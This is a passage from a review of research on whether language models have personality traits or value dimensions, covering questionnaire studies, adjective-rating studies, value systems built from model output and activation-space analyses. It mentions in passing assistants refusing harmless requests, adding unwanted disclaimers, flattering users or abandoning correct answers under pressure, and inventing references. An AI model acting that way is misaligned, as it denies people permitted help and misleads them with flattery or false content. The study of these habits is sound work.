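Other researchers have found more stable differences. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models questionnaires repeatedly in several languages. Differences between models explained a substantial part of the variation in answers, and models from the same provider could differ. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, though personality scores were more stable than scores for psychological symptoms.

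Questionnaire answers can identify a model without revealing much about its personality. If one assistant scores 4.1 on agreeableness every time and another scores 4.2, a program could learn to tell them apart perfectly, although no user would notice the difference. Stable response biases and refusals would also help to identify a model, and the multilingual study treats missing answers as information about the model.

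In the multilingual study, researchers could identify models across languages, but less well than within one language. A trait should survive translation to the extent that the translated items mean the same thing, whereas a habit tied to particular wording may not. The researchers conclude that the profiles are not arbitrary but do depend on the prompt, and they describe the validity of human questionnaires for models as provisional. Both studies suggest that models have stable response patterns, but neither establishes that these patterns are the Big Five.

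### Six features of personality

*LLMs Aren't Human*, which Zierahn and colleagues published in March 2026, before their study of 244 models, reviews studies in which language models took Big Five tests. It concludes that the models don't fully meet any of six criteria that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits. By these criteria, a trait is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and provides a useful summary of it.

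"Fully" is a demanding standard, since people also behave differently at work and at home, and their traits change slowly with age. The conclusion also depends on the tests under review, because some of the six failures could disappear with a different test. Others depend on the models or can't be resolved without evidence that no questionnaire can provide.

How useful the summary is depends most on the questionnaire. Zierahn and colleagues point out that items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to a chatbot. Their July study found that adapted items could be suitable, so this objection applies to the original wording. But a suitable item may still not be useful, because an assistant can give a sensible answer to "Focuses on negative aspects" even if nobody choosing an assistant needs to know the answer.

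Differences between models could also appear with other questions. With a questionnaire written for language models instead of people, Contreras found five factors that remained after averaging each model's runs. The March review's finding of one socially desirable profile may therefore apply only to models' answers to Big Five items.

Stability over time is easy for a model to achieve, whether or not the questionnaire measures anything. A model's weights don't change unless someone retrains it, so the same prompt gives the same probabilities a year later. Even so, Zierahn and colleagues review mixed evidence, some of which shows limited stability. Companies often update models without changing their names, so a retest may compare two different systems. In a fair test, researchers would keep the weights fixed and also change the wording to see whether the scores are consistent.

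Consistency across situations is harder to achieve. Zierahn and colleagues cite many studies in which prompts, assigned personalities and conversation partners changed the scores. Changes caused by an assigned personality are poor evidence against a default character, because an honest actor can play a liar on request. Changes caused by rewording or an ordinary conversation are stronger evidence. But traits require only that the differences between individuals persist. If a stressful conversation makes every assistant one point less agreeable, their ranking stays the same. With a better instrument, researchers could average over many situations and check whether the ranking holds, but the instrument couldn't create a consistent ranking if the models didn't have one.

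Showing that a trait influences behaviour requires evidence from outside the questionnaire. Rewording the items can't show this, and good reliability doesn't guarantee it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models playing personas had about the same alpha as people on the BFI, but their scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06.

Questionnaires alone also can't show that a trait is internal. Peereboom and colleagues say the same of questionnaires given to people, because factor analysis can make an unobserved cause more plausible but can't prove that it exists. Whether a trait is internal may eventually be easier to test in models, because researchers can examine a model's internal computations much more easily than a person's.

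A different instrument could therefore plausibly satisfy the requirements for a useful summary and for individual differences. Fixed weights satisfy the stability requirement in a narrow sense, and the other three requirements remain open. Zierahn and colleagues accept that models may have other stable characteristics, such as style. Their argument is best read as a case against using Big Five questionnaires on language models without first checking the questionnaires, rather than as evidence that models have no lasting tendencies.

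### Absent or undetected

People who say that language models lack the Big Five may mean that assistants don't have qualities such as warmth and orderliness, that assistants have these qualities but don't differ in them, or that assistants differ in them along dimensions other than the usual five. Questionnaire studies provide different evidence on each claim.

Factor analyses of questionnaire answers can't show that assistants lack a quality such as agreeableness, because if every assistant were equally agreeable, no agreeableness factor would appear. Many studies report that models give socially desirable answers, which is consistent with assistants all being agreeable, although models may also have learned to describe themselves that way without being so.

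There is much better evidence that assistants rate themselves similarly on the Big Five than that they behave alike. Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near the middle of each trait, and Zierahn and colleagues found that only 3% of the variance lay between models. The two groups disagree about whether the typical profile is neutral or desirable, perhaps because they tested different models with different items. Unlike a person, who can remember how tidy their desk is when rating their own tidiness, a model that receives a questionnaire item in a new conversation has no record of its earlier conversations. Its answer may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about itself rather than how it behaves.

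The third claim has mixed support. In every study here, the models' answers have a different factor structure from people's answers. But if the answers don't reflect behaviour, their structure can't show how behaviour is organised.

Finding no differences is informative only if the questionnaire could have detected them. The persona experiments are some evidence that it could, since large models' scores change when a prompt describes a different personality. But those prompts specify which traits the model should report, and a default assistant gets no such description.

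A better check would start with assistants known to differ. For example, researchers could train two copies of one model, one to be brusque and one warm, using sample conversations that never mention personality. Human raters who didn't know which copy was which would confirm that the two behaved differently. Both copies would then fill in a balanced questionnaire. If their agreeableness scores matched the ratings, similar scores among other assistants would be decent evidence that those assistants are similar in warmth. If both copies described themselves as equally kind, the questionnaire would have failed to detect a difference that people could see.

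## Conversations with language models rated on human trait adjectives

Researchers can have someone talk to a language model, or read its conversations, and then rate it on a long list of trait adjectives, much as people rated their acquaintances in the research behind the Big Five. A factor analysis of these ratings is closer to the original psycholexical method than a study of the model's self-reports, because it starts from observed behaviour and leaves the number of dimensions open.

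### Ten dimensions for voice assistants

Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, applied the method to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. They doubted that a list of adjectives compiled for people would suit machines, so they collected new ones. They asked 135 people to describe an assistant in five adjectives, had 30 people try all three assistants in a laboratory and describe each one, and extracted adjectives from 30,000 online reviews. They then added 339 adjectives that Goldberg had selected for describing people. After they removed slang, difficult words and near-synonyms, 349 adjectives remained.

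In the second stage, 744 people in the United States each rated one assistant, usually the one they used most, on all 349 adjectives. The analysis produced ten factors that together explained 49% of the variance.

| Factor | Adjectives with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, negligent, deceitful |
| Dysfunctional | reckless, lazy, irritated |
| Serviceable | informative, functional, capable |
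| Unstable | nervous, depressive, rude |
| Approachable | peaceful, easy-going, gentle |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, funny |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, willing, likeable |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, fastidious, scrupulous |
| Self-Conscious | independent, assertive, competitive |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, intrusive |

Völkel and colleagues conclude that these dimensions differ from the Big Five in both number and content, though their own comparison shows some overlap in content. They find agreeableness words spread over Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting, and they link Unstable to neuroticism and Serviceable to conscientiousness. An analysis of people that kept ten factors might also split agreeableness into three, so the mix of social and technical qualities within dimensions is better evidence of a difference. For example, "inoperable" loads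 on the Dysfunctional factor alongside "moody" and "bad-tempered".

Some of the ratings look careless. The Confrontational factor, whose words include "abusive" and "cruel", correlates positively (0.27) with Social-Assisting, whose words include "amiable" and "benevolent". Perhaps some raters called most words typical of their assistant and others called most untypical, a response bias like the one in models' questionnaire answers. The survey took 17 minutes on average, or about three seconds per word. Völkel and colleagues excluded people who failed too many attention checks, but attentive raters can still have this bias.

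The ten factors also can't all reflect differences between assistants. About 194 people rated Siri, 245 rated Alexa and 305 rated Google Assistant, and the average profiles of three assistants can differ in at most two independent directions. At least eight of the factors therefore depend on people rating the same assistant differently. Some of those people may have had different experiences, since an assistant that mishears someone's accent will seem more ignorant to that person. Others may have judged the same behaviour differently.

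### Eight dimensions for one chatbot

*The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Kovačević, Holz and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to a large language model and found eight dimensions. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists them as decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. All the ratings were of a single model, so the variation in them must have come from the conversations, the chatbot's settings or the people who judged it.

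Instability and neuroticism are separate dimensions here, although neuroticism in people is a kind of emotional instability. The distinction may be real, since a chatbot can be erratic without seeming anxious, or the analysis may have kept too many factors. In *Chatbots With Attitude*, also from 2024, Kovačević, Boschung and colleagues reduced the eight dimensions to five. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) interpret the reduction as an apparent admission that the original dimensions overlapped with the Big Five.

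Dregger and colleagues make the same criticism of Völkel's dimensions, warning that researchers who start from machine-specific words may rediscover familiar traits and give them new names. That is a fair objection to calling the dimensions new. But if users react differently to an assistant's calm manner and its eagerness to help, a designer has good reason to treat them separately, even if both belong to agreeableness.

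Dregger and colleagues then tested a mixture of human and machine-specific dimensions in three experiments with 395 participants. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to chatbots, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct dimension. In the third experiment, the BFI-2 questionnaire had poor reliability and an uninterpretable factor structure. The experiments measured how users perceived the chatbots, so models' difficulty in describing themselves can't explain this result. Such experiments use few chatbot designs, which leaves little variation to analyse and might partly explain it.

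### Four hundred interviews

In *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach*, Müller and Sütterlin (2025) obtained ratings of various language models' behaviour in 400 interview-like interactions, on adjectives commonly used for human traits. An exploratory factor analysis of the ratings gave five stable factors: Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness. Müller and Sütterlin conclude that humans and language models have different personality traits.

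The names of the factors suggest more overlap than that. Psychologists often call the low end of agreeableness "antagonism", and a factor's direction is arbitrary because reversing the sign of all its loadings leaves the implied correlations unchanged. Conscientiousness has the same name as the human trait. Simple-Mindedness sounds like the opposite of intellect, the form the fifth human factor took in German. Spirit and Negative Introversion could be two parts of extraversion, with some neuroticism in the second.

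Comparing the factors by name is guesswork, because two factors with the same name can have different loadings. A much better test would be to have people rate other people on the same adjectives and calculate the Tucker congruence between the two sets of factors. If Antagonism were agreeableness reversed, the claim of a different structure would depend on the other four factors.

The meaning of the factors also depends on how the 400 interviews differed. If the interviews came from only a few models, or from characters that the models were told to play, we would learn little from the factors about how default assistants differ.

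Who gave the ratings matters just as much. Suppose an interview contains no evidence about punctuality. A language model acting as the rater may still call the interviewed model punctual, because its answers are well organised and organised people tend to be punctual. Human raters make such guesses too, so with either kind of rater the correlations will partly reflect how trait words go together in general. That pattern need not look like the Big Five, since Cutler and Condon found only three clear dimensions in the trait words themselves. A structure other than the Big Five is therefore weak evidence that models behave differently from people, unless the study can rule out this kind of guessing.

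An interview also covers only some of a model's behaviour. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation and modesty, and had models choose between two reasonable courses of action. Some scenarios asked what the model itself would do, while others had it advise a user or carry out a task. Across nine models, a model's first-person profile correlated with its task profile at an average of 0.63. Noise explains little of the difference between the profiles, since profiles from two halves of the scenarios in a single setting correlated at 0.93.

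Interviews probably produce mostly first-person talk, so raters may miss habits that appear when a model edits an essay or writes code. But the 0.63 compares the 20 patterns within each model, and doesn't measure whether the models rank differently in interviews and tasks. If every model became equally more organised during tasks, interviews would still show which one was the most organised.

### Do the premises of the lexical hypothesis hold?

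The lexical hypothesis holds for language models only if speakers notice how models differ, care about the differences, and have had enough time to develop words for them.

People notice qualities in machines. In Völkel's laboratory study, 90% of the participants used the word "helpful" and 67% used "friendly". But a word that fits every assistant doesn't distinguish between them, and people need to compare assistants to notice how they differ. Someone who calls a colleague moody has known hundreds of other people, whereas the people in Völkel's first survey had used an average of only 1.8 voice assistants each.

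Some differences are also too rare for one person to notice. Suppose one assistant refuses one in 50 harmless requests that sound risky and another refuses one in 25. After 20 such requests, 67% of the first assistant's users and 44% of the second's will have seen no refusals. A researcher who sends thousands of requests will find that the second assistant refuses twice as often, but users are unlikely to develop a word for a difference that few of them have seen.

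There is better evidence that users care about an assistant's manner. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 people a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 with a slider for each of the eight GPT-3 dimensions. They used it to talk through stress at work, a nightmare and a team conflict. Participants wanted decency, engagement and serviceability in all three conversations, but adjusted other dimensions to suit each one. In Dregger and colleagues' experiments, changing a chatbot's personality affected how satisfied users were and whether they intended to keep using it. The researchers created the variation in both studies, so neither shows that existing assistants differ enough for users to care.

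A difference can also matter to someone who doesn't notice it. If an assistant overpraises a person's business plan, they may be delighted with the conversation and never connect the praise with the money they later lose. The lexical hypothesis gives little reason to expect a word for such a habit until enough people have recognised it.

The third premise, about time, is the hardest to defend. English speakers developed their words for human character over many generations, but ChatGPT has been public for less than four years. Developers also replace their models often, so a model's habit may disappear before anyone names it.

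However, speakers can borrow words much faster than they can invent them. Völkel and colleagues collected reviews containing "clunky", "laggy" and "temperamental", and people in an earlier study had called chatbots "robotic". Borrowing makes the lack of time to invent words less serious, but borrowed words can be misleading. Someone who calls a chatbot "temperamental" may mean only that it sometimes fails to load, but a researcher who finds the word on a human trait list will probably read it as neuroticism.

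### Qualities the list leaves out

Zierahn and colleagues think it highly implausible that traits created for humans are as meaningful for language models. A list of human trait adjectives can also miss traits it has no words for, as the early English studies missed honesty. If no adjective on the list describes needless refusals or unwanted disclaimers, a rater can report those habits only indirectly, perhaps by calling a model "timid" or "uncooperative".

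A defender of the human list can reply that users already describe machines in these words. The most common descriptions in Völkel's survey were "helpful", "friendly", "funny", "polite" and "nice", which people also use for one another. Zierahn and colleagues themselves allow that personality tests might provide a standard vocabulary for describing how models interact with people, without implying that models have human personalities.

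The reply looks weaker if we count every word rather than just the most common ones. Völkel's three methods produced 626 different adjectives. Adding Goldberg's 339 brought the total to only 870, so the two lists shared 95 words. About 85% of the words users chose were therefore missing from the human list. That figure exaggerates the difference in meaning, since the missing words included slang, general praise such as "awesome" and, no doubt, many near-synonyms of words on Goldberg's list.

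Some of the strongest adjectives in Völkel's Artificial factor, such as "synthetic" and "robotic", describe machines. Without them, the factor could have emerged only from human trait words such as "monotonous", "passionless" and "simple-minded", which suggests that leaving out machine words can hide a dimension. Müller and Sütterlin's Simple-Mindedness may be what remains of the same dimension without the machine words, although nobody has tested this.

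Researchers could test the objection by having people rate the same conversations on both the human trait words and added words such as "preachy" and "long-winded". If scores on the human trait words predicted ratings on the added words, the human list would be good enough. If ratings on the added words were independent of those scores but correlated with one another, the human list would be missing a dimension.

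### Adding "sycophantic"

Newer usage may fill some of the gaps. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues report that OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5 listed "reduced sycophancy" among the improvements. "Sycophantic" is an old word for people who flatter the powerful, and now also describes models that praise users or agree with them too readily. This looks like a fast example of the lexical hypothesis, although the new usage doesn't come purely from ordinary speech, because developers and researchers have helped spread it.

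Adding "sycophantic" to the list might still not reveal a dimension. Völkel and colleagues excluded "antagonistic" and "opportunistic" as too difficult for raters, and would probably have excluded "sycophantic" for the same reason. Even if they had kept it, a single word could not form a factor.

The word "sycophantic" would need related words alongside it, but researchers merge near-synonyms such as "fawning" and "ingratiating" before a survey because paraphrases can form a factor simply by meaning the same thing. It would be better to add words or short phrases for distinct habits, such as praising weak work and giving way when a user objects. If these habits go together across many models, sycophancy is a useful dimension; otherwise, people have been using one word for several different problems. Older words may already cover part of this, since Kovačević and colleagues found a dimension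 of subservience.

### Differences between models or between raters

A rating reflects both the behaviour and the person judging it. Suppose all assistants behave identically, but people differ in how much they like assistants, and this difference accounts for 40% of the variance in ratings on each of ten positive adjectives. Every pair of those adjectives will correlate at 0.4, and a factor analysis will produce a dimension on which all ten load at √0.4 ≈ 0.63, which a researcher could easily mistake for a trait of the assistants.

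Something similar probably affects Völkel's results. Völkel and colleagues observe that most of their dimensions are clearly desirable or undesirable, and that the negative ones tend to correlate with each other (Confrontational and Unstable at 0.64, for example). They tried to limit the problem by excluding words for an assistant's effect on the user, keeping "bored" but dropping "boring", but "annoying" and "entertaining" were still on the final list. Liking may not fully explain this, because *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* found a similar contrast between desirable and undesirable traits in words alone, with nobody being rated.

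Ratings also depend on whether people know that an AI wrote the text. An article in Communications of the ACM describes research by Hang Jiang and colleagues, who had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write as 32 personas with different combinations of Big Five traits. People judged a persona's traits less accurately when they knew the writer was an AI.

Researchers can reduce the influence of individual raters by averaging several people's ratings of each conversation. If the conversation accounts for 20% of the variance in a single rating and the raters' errors are independent, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71. A factor analysis of those averages would reflect differences between conversations much more than an analysis of single ratings would.

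Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. If everyone mistakes long answers for intelligent ones, a long-winded model will seem intelligent to all ten raters, and adding a hundred more won't correct the error. To detect this bias, researchers could show raters a short and a long version of each answer and check whether the ratings of intelligence change.

Researchers sometimes want to measure the shared impression itself. Dregger and colleagues' definition of artificial personality includes the impression of individuality that a machine gives its users, and a company designing a customer-service assistant may care mostly about that impression. But to find out how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, researchers have to count the cases, because the users it gave way to may well have rated it "open-minded".

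## Value dimensions drawn from what models write

A list of human trait words may leave out qualities that only language models have. An alternative is to collect words from text that models have written. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* and arrived at five dimensions of values, not personality. A value is something a person considers important, such as honesty or adventure, while a trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way. Someone can value punctuality and always be late, and an assistant might advise every user to be careful but invent references when helping them write an essay.

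According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), most work on models' values uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed for people. The theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, tend to conflict. The values form four broader groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether a system built from models' own output would describe models better than Schwartz's.

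### From model text to five factors

The researchers started with tens of thousands of pieces of model output, including advice to users and replies to unsafe requests. A language model extracted short statements that revealed a value, such as encouragement to take a challenging course. Another model, Kaleido, named the values behind each statement. After adding words that models had listed in an earlier study, the researchers had 1,183 different values. They reduced these to 123 by removing near-duplicates and keeping the more frequent word. For example, "well-being", which appeared 14,701 times, replaced "health", which appeared 826 times.

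Next, they created 693 subjects by pairing each of 33 instruction-tuned models with 21 different prompts. One prompt was the standard "You are a helpful assistant". Each of the other 20 gave the model a goal, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules and laws. Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value.

The researchers scored the answers on every value with ValueLlama, a model that Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. ValueLlama estimates the probability that a statement supports a value and subtracts the probability that it opposes the value. If those are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is 0.85. Values irrelevant to the statement get no score. The researchers averaged the scores over each subject's statements, which gave a table of 693 rows and 123 columns, and ran a principal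 component analysis on it.

The scree plot levelled off at the fifth or sixth component, and the researchers kept five because those were reliable. They also dropped some values to get clearer loadings and higher reliability, leaving 92 values.

| Factor | Number of values | Examples | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
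| Rule-following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.72 |

The differences in alpha mostly reflect the number of values in each dimension. Social Responsibility's alpha of 0.96 for 43 values implies an average correlation of about 0.34, while Rationality's 0.72 for four values implies about 0.39, so the Rationality values are at least as closely related. The alphas are also less certain than the reported intervals suggest. The 95% interval for Rationality, 0.69 to 0.75, is what 693 independent subjects would give. With only the 33 models as subjects, it would run from about 0.5 to 0.84.

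Most of the factors closely resemble parts of Schwartz's theory. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security and 0.60 with self-direction, so it resembles his contrast between conservation and openness to change. Self-competence correlates at 0.66 with achievement, and Social Responsibility at 0.65 with benevolence. Rationality is the exception, since its highest correlation with any of the ten values is 0.47. Ye and colleagues see this as a difference between models and people. It may equally reflect a gap in Schwartz's list, which has no value for objectivity or evidence.

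### Three tests against Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's four broad groups and his ten values. The table shows the main results. Higher numbers are better in every column except RMSEA.

| Value system | CFI | RMSEA | Safer model identified | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% (± 9) | −1.26 | 2.16 |
| Schwartz, four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% (± 15) | not tested | not tested |
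| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% (± 16) | −1.40 | 2.13 |

The first test was a confirmatory factor analysis. The researchers derived their five factors from half of the data and tested them on the other half. For Schwartz's systems, they used an embedding model to assign the same values to his categories by meaning. The five factors had the best CFI but the worst RMSEA, and no system came near the usual cut-offs of 0.95 for CFI and 0.06 for RMSEA. The comparison also favoured the new system, because the researchers had already removed values that didn't load clearly on its factors. The two halves may also have shared models and prompts, which would make the test easier to pass.

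The second test used an external criterion, the safety scores that 17 models had received on SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmful requests. The researchers measured each model's values from its replies to prompts from the benchmark. They then trained a classifier to give each model a score s, a weighted sum of its values, and to estimate the chance that model i is safer than model j:

P(i safer than j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

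Social Responsibility, Rule-following and Rationality raised a model's predicted safety, while Risk-taking and Self-competence lowered it.

The classifier's 87% accuracy is well above chance, though some of the comparisons were easy. Fourteen of the models had safety scores above 80, and the other three scored between 44 and 63. A classifier that could only tell those two groups apart, and guessed whenever both models came from the same group, would be right about 65% of the time. The six-point advantage over Schwartz's four groups is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Another human value system may do nearly as well. In the 2024 study that introduced this test, Ye and colleagues got 86% accuracy from the best of four existing value theories. They also found that Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did.

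The value scores also overlap too much with the safety ratings they are used to predict. If a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, its reply is safe, and ValueLlama will probably rate the same reply as responsible and law-abiding. The test then mainly shows that two ways of rating replies to harmful requests agree. A harder test would measure values from ordinary advice and use those scores to predict safety.

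Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt and found that each model's five scores from value questions correlated with its five scores from harmful requests at an average of 0.87. But this correlation is calculated within each model, so it doesn't show whether the models rank in the same order on both sets of prompts.

Even if the five dimensions predicted safety perfectly, that wouldn't show they are complete. A single measure of how often a model refuses harmful requests might predict safety very well, but it wouldn't measure whether the model is long-winded or flatters its users.

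For the third test, the researchers calculated a target score for each value from data on which of two replies people preferred. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write replies that scored close to these targets. Training on the five factors made replies slightly more harmless than training on Schwartz's ten values did, and almost equally helpful. The paper reports no margin of error for these figures, so the 0.03 difference in helpfulness may be noise.

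The targets were at the maximum for every factor except Risk-taking, which was at the minimum. The factors at the maximum included Self-competence, which the safety classifier had associated with less safe models. Perhaps people generally prefer confident, proactive replies, even though those qualities are a bad sign in a reply to a harmful request. Whatever the reason, the system's success as a training target depends on what people like in a reply, so it is poor evidence about how models naturally differ.

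### An earlier attempt with three dimensions

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, had already tried to derive a value system from models' own words, using a method called ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models which words best described their values, and varied sampling settings such as temperature to create 525 respondents. The answers contained 43,884 words, of which 197 were distinct value terms. The researchers grouped words that tended to appear in the same answers, clustered them by meaning and had GPT-4 name the groups, which produced three dimensions: Competence, Character and Integrity. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models, has adopted them as "LLMs' Unique Value System".

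Ye and colleagues criticise each stage of this method. They argue that direct questions lead to flattering answers, and they found nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism in the resulting word list. They also doubt, with good reason, that changing the temperature produces subjects with different values.

Ye and colleagues' most important criticism of ValueLex is that words appearing in the same answer need not reflect values that go together. A model that has just listed "accuracy" may leave out "precision" to avoid repetition, even if it would endorse both. To test this, they matched the ValueLex words to Schwartz's values and found that the pattern mostly contradicted his circular arrangement of them. This evidence is weaker than the argument, because the test assumes that models' values should follow that arrangement. If models have a value system of their own, we should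 expect a mismatch.

The two studies also differ on whether models' values conflict. Biedma and colleagues say that their three dimensions do not inherently conflict, while Ye and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between Risk-taking and Rule-following. The prompts may explain the difference. A model that lists its own values has little reason to mention thrill-seeking, but Ye and colleagues told some of their subjects to want excitement and others to obey every rule.

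Biedma and colleagues also applied ValueLex to base models and got 564 distinct words and four dimensions resembling Schwartz's four groups. One base model listed family, health and faith among its values. The researchers conclude that later training moves models away from human values. However, a base model that continues the line "List your values" is probably imitating the people who wrote such lists.

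### How much came from the prompts

In Ye and colleagues' data, 660 of the 693 subjects had instructions about what to value. Such instructions can produce the dimensions that the analysis later finds, as can persona prompts containing trait words. The 20 prompts are based on Schwartz's theory, and those about achievement, excitement, obeying rules and caring for others correspond to four of the five factors.

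Ye and colleagues defend the prompts by arguing that they cover a wide range of values and that companies often give models a role. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the values models can express, but most of the 693 rows then provide little information about how default assistants differ.

The prompts explain the Rationality factor least well, because none of them mentions logic or evidence. Rationality is therefore the best candidate for a dimension that the researchers didn't put in, although it has only four values and the lowest alpha. Ye and colleagues could check this by comparing the 33 models under the default prompt alone. Thirty-three models are too few for a full analysis of 92 values, but enough to see whether the four Rationality values still correlate.

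### How much came from the scorer

ValueLlama may also have created some of the structure. When a model recommends equal pay, ValueLlama can score the same sentence as supporting equity, equality and justice. Those scores will rise and fall together whether or not the model has a general concern for fairness. Removing duplicates didn't prevent this, since "equity" and "equality" both remained, as did "punctuality" and "timeliness".

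Ye and colleagues (2024) present it as a strength that ValueLlama has learned how values are related, and suggest that this makes its results more coherent. Across 17 models, questionnaire scores for Schwartz's values were almost all positively correlated, while ValueLlama's scores came much closer to his circle. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which proposes standards for psychological research on language models, calls such methods promising for this reason. But a scorer that has already learned which values belong together could produce the circle from almost anyone's text.

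The study's results for people make this worry more serious. Scores from 791 blogs also roughly followed Schwartz's circle. But for the same broad group of values, they correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with scores from an established method that counts value-related words. With 791 blogs, a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from zero, and three of the four were below that. The low correlations may be mostly due to the word-counting method. In one example, it counted "friendly" towards the writer's values although the word described a classmate. Even so, a scorer that supplied the structure itself would also produce the right structure with little agreement about individual writers.

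ValueLlama classified about 90% of held-out questionnaire items correctly, but those items were written to express one value clearly, and ordinary advice expresses values much less clearly. Ye and colleagues also tested 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 of their 123 values in each one, which they take as evidence that the list is comprehensive. The high average could also mean that the scorer detects values too readily. In either case, a test limited to the listed values can't show whether any are missing.

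A useful control would be to run the whole analysis on text written by people. If the same five factors appeared, they would not be specific to language models, and might come from the scorer. *Value Portrait* (2025) ties its scores to human data instead of relying only on a model's judgement. People rated how closely replies from real conversations matched their own thoughts, and the researchers recorded which replies appealed to people with which values. They then used these items to test 44 models. The method relies on Schwartz's values, so it can't find new dimensions.

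### Applying the method to personality

The same steps could produce a list of traits, but the first program would have to extract what a model does, such as giving way after one objection, instead of what it endorses, such as standing firm. The prompts would have to include ordinary work such as editing and coding, because answers to requests for advice mainly show what a model recommends to other people. The program that names the traits would need words for habits such as needless refusals. Kaleido, a model built to name values, was not designed to supply those words.

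The subjects should be default assistants from many developers. Researchers could measure each trait from a separate set of replies, so that one reply can't raise the scores on a dozen similar traits at once. Human raters would have to check the scores, except those for habits a program can count, such as the number of words in a reply.

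## Dimensions found in models' internal activations

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also look for dimensions in the numbers it computes while it writes. This doesn't require a questionnaire or a decision in advance about which traits belong together. But researchers still have to choose which characters or traits the model will act out, and that choice affects the dimensions they find.

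### Turning a trait into a direction

A token's activation at one layer of a model is a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. Certain directions in that space correspond to features of the text, as Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind.

Geng and colleagues computed a trait's direction by subtracting the average activation for its opposite. Other researchers subtract the average for answers in which they told the model to avoid the trait:

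v = (average activation when showing the trait) − (average activation when avoiding it)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If warm answers average (3, 1) and cold answers average (1, 1), the warmth direction is the difference, (2, 0). A new answer at (2.5, 4) counts as fairly warm because its first number is closer to 3 than to 1. Its second number doesn't matter because the direction has a zero there. For a role such as "pirate", researchers can instead subtract the average over all roles from the pirate average, which shows how pirate answers differ from those of a typical character.

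The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can put the directions for hundreds of characters in a table, with one row for each character and one column for each number in the activation, and run a principal component analysis on it.

### A space of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this method to three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They used Claude to help write a list of 275 roles, from "editor" to "ghost", with five prompts for each. In each role, the models answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the model answering had played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or not played it.

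The researchers averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately, so one role could produce two vectors. The table shows how many components they needed to explain 70% of the variance and lists some of the roles at each end of the first three components.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
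| First component | bohemian, trickster / engineer, analyst | bohemian, wanderer / evaluator, examiner | ghost, hermit / interpreter, tutor |
| Second component | chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / procrastinator, amateur | egregore, swarm / teenager, amateur |
| Third component | archaeologist, collector / teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

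Beckmann and Butlin call this space "remarkably low-dimensional", though they say the evidence is limited to one study of fairly small models. Four components are few for 448 vectors, but Llama needed almost five times as many as Gemma for the same list of roles, so the study doesn't support any particular number of dimensions for language models in general.

The first component is the most consistent across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions on it. It runs from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles that resemble an ordinary chatbot. When Lu and colleagues added the default assistant, it fell within 3% of one end of the range. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range away from either end.

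They then defined the assistant axis more directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The later components are harder to interpret. The second runs from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma. Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

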